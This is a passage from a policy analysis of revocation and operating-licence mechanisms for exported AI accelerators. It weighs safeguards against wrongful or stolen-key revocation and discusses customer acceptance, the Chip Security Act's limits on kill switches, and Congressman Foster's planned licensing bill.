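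| Measure | One wrongful revocation | Stolen revocation key | What the authority gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three signatures from five key holders | Prevented only if the holders examine the evidence separately | The thief needs three keys | Speed, and revocation stops if three holders are unavailable |
| Two-week delay | The owner has time to object or move work elsewhere | The authority has time to cancel the false list | Two more weeks of work by each diverted chip |
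| Slowing to a tenth of normal speed | The owner can still recover data | A tenth of the computing power survives | A tenth of the computing power stays with the smuggler |
| A cap on new entries in each list | No effect | The attack takes much longer | Quick revocation of very large shipments |

If each of five keys has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least three that year is about one in 100,000. But the key holders might use the same signing device or software, and a flaw in it would expose all the keys together. Requiring several signatures for licences also means that chips would stop working if too few holders were available to renew the licences.

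The two-week delay would be worth only about $240 per accelerator to a smuggler, given the earlier estimate that a working one is worth an extra $17 a day. The firmware could time the delay by counting clock cycles. The authority would need a separate key for cancellations, since a thief with the revocation key could otherwise sign a new false list after each correction. Operating licences already provide a delay, because a chip with two unused 18-day licences can run for at least 36 days after the issuing service fails.

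Slowing revoked chips instead of stopping them is more useful when an attacker revokes many chips at once than when a single chip is revoked by mistake. In large training runs, GPUs regularly wait for one another's results, so one chip running at a tenth of its speed can hold back thousands of others. A chip that stops completely is easier to notice and replace. If the authority prefers slowing, the firmware should at least tell the operator why the chip is slow.

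A cap could limit each list to 10,000 new chips and make the firmware wait a week of running time before accepting another. A thief would then need 100 weeks to stop a million chips. Of these measures, a delay with a separate cancellation key seems the best trade-off, because it helps with both kinds of failure and gives up about 1% of the benefit of refusing the chip.

### Whether customers would still buy

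Chinese customers are the most likely to object, and the H20 episode showed that suspicion alone can cause trouble for Nvidia. But Nvidia now has less to lose in China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200 chips under licence there and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

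Lawful customers in other countries matter more. They depend on American export approvals for new chips, but the chips they already own keep working if relations with Washington deteriorate. An operating licence would end that security, and a foreign government might reasonably refuse to build public services on chips that an American authority could disable. If the requirement covered every American vendor, Nvidia would not lose these customers to AMD, but it might lose some to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

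Farm machinery offers a more encouraging precedent. In 2022, Russian troops took about $5 million worth of equipment from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it reached Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. Farmers still buy Deere's machines, though many resent the company's software because it has made them depend on dealers for repairs. They seem to accept a lock used against thieves much more readily than one that gives the maker power over ordinary owners.

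Customers might also accept a revocation check if it let them buy chips they could not otherwise get. Under one version of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

Nvidia's position has moved under pressure. In August 2025 it defended optional software under the user's control. In November 2026 it made its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings*. Monitoring a chip falls well short of stopping it, but the company gave up the principle that the user decides.

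The hearings concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Southeast Asia. Yildirim cites a report in The Information that Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive helped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reach China. According to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026), Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections. Ending sales did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had, but if those chips had needed operating licences, the authority could also have withheld the licences.

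### What the Chip Security Act requires

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a version of the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. This version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips that are exported or change hands abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

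Such a mechanism need not involve software on the chip, since Commerce could accept periodic inspections or regular statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips. Another option is to check a chip's location by measuring the delay in its replies to a trusted server. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this on H100s. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that inspections at predictable times would let an owner hide evidence beforehand.

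Huizenga's text includes a clause that keeps it from mandating refusal. Under the clause, nothing in the text may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). The wording appears to cover slowing a chip as well as stopping it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which discusses a draft of the bill, reports that the draft postponed throttling until after a feasibility study.

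The clause does not prevent Nvidia from voluntarily building a refusal mechanism, and another provision preserves the government's existing enforcement powers. But Commerce would struggle to use this law to demand an operating licence that can stop a chip from working.

The bill could still help a later refusal scheme by producing the kind of records an authority would need to decide which chips to revoke. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and require companies to supply that information. It could also require reports of failed checks and attempted tampering.

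Within two years, Commerce would also have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. It would then have up to two more years to require any improvements. If the bill became law in December 2026, those requirements might not apply until the end of 2030. The clause on kill switches would also cover these requirements.

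The industry has opposed even the location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). In July Beijing also denounced the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures into the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

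The bill's prospects improved sharply on 3 December, when Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. They had not released the final text by 4 December, so its wording on kill switches could still differ from Huizenga's.

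Huang appeared before Scott's committee the same day and acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025, Nvidia had dismissed smuggling as a losing proposition, so his admission weakens one of the company's arguments for leaving the problem to existing controls.

### Foster's plan for licences

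Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he was preparing a bill to regulate chip exports. It would make regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from booting without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored, included the tracking but not the boot restriction.

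In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately accepted that the Act's requirements were technically possible. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) reports Foster as saying that they never put this in writing but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. The claim is plausible because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

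Foster's account is about tracking, so it doesn't show whether Nvidia thinks it could build a reliable way to refuse revoked accelerators. A location check can run as ordinary software that reports to a server, but a licence check has to keep working even when the owner tries to defeat it. Nvidia has never said publicly that it could build such a licence check.

Foster now plans a separate bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. The bill would have to overcome objections that the Chip Security Act avoided by leaving out kill switches, and the committee's unanimous vote for tracking is weak evidence of how its members would vote on refusal. Huizenga's clause limits only how Commerce may read the Chip Security Act, so Congress could still require operating licences in a separate law such as Foster's.
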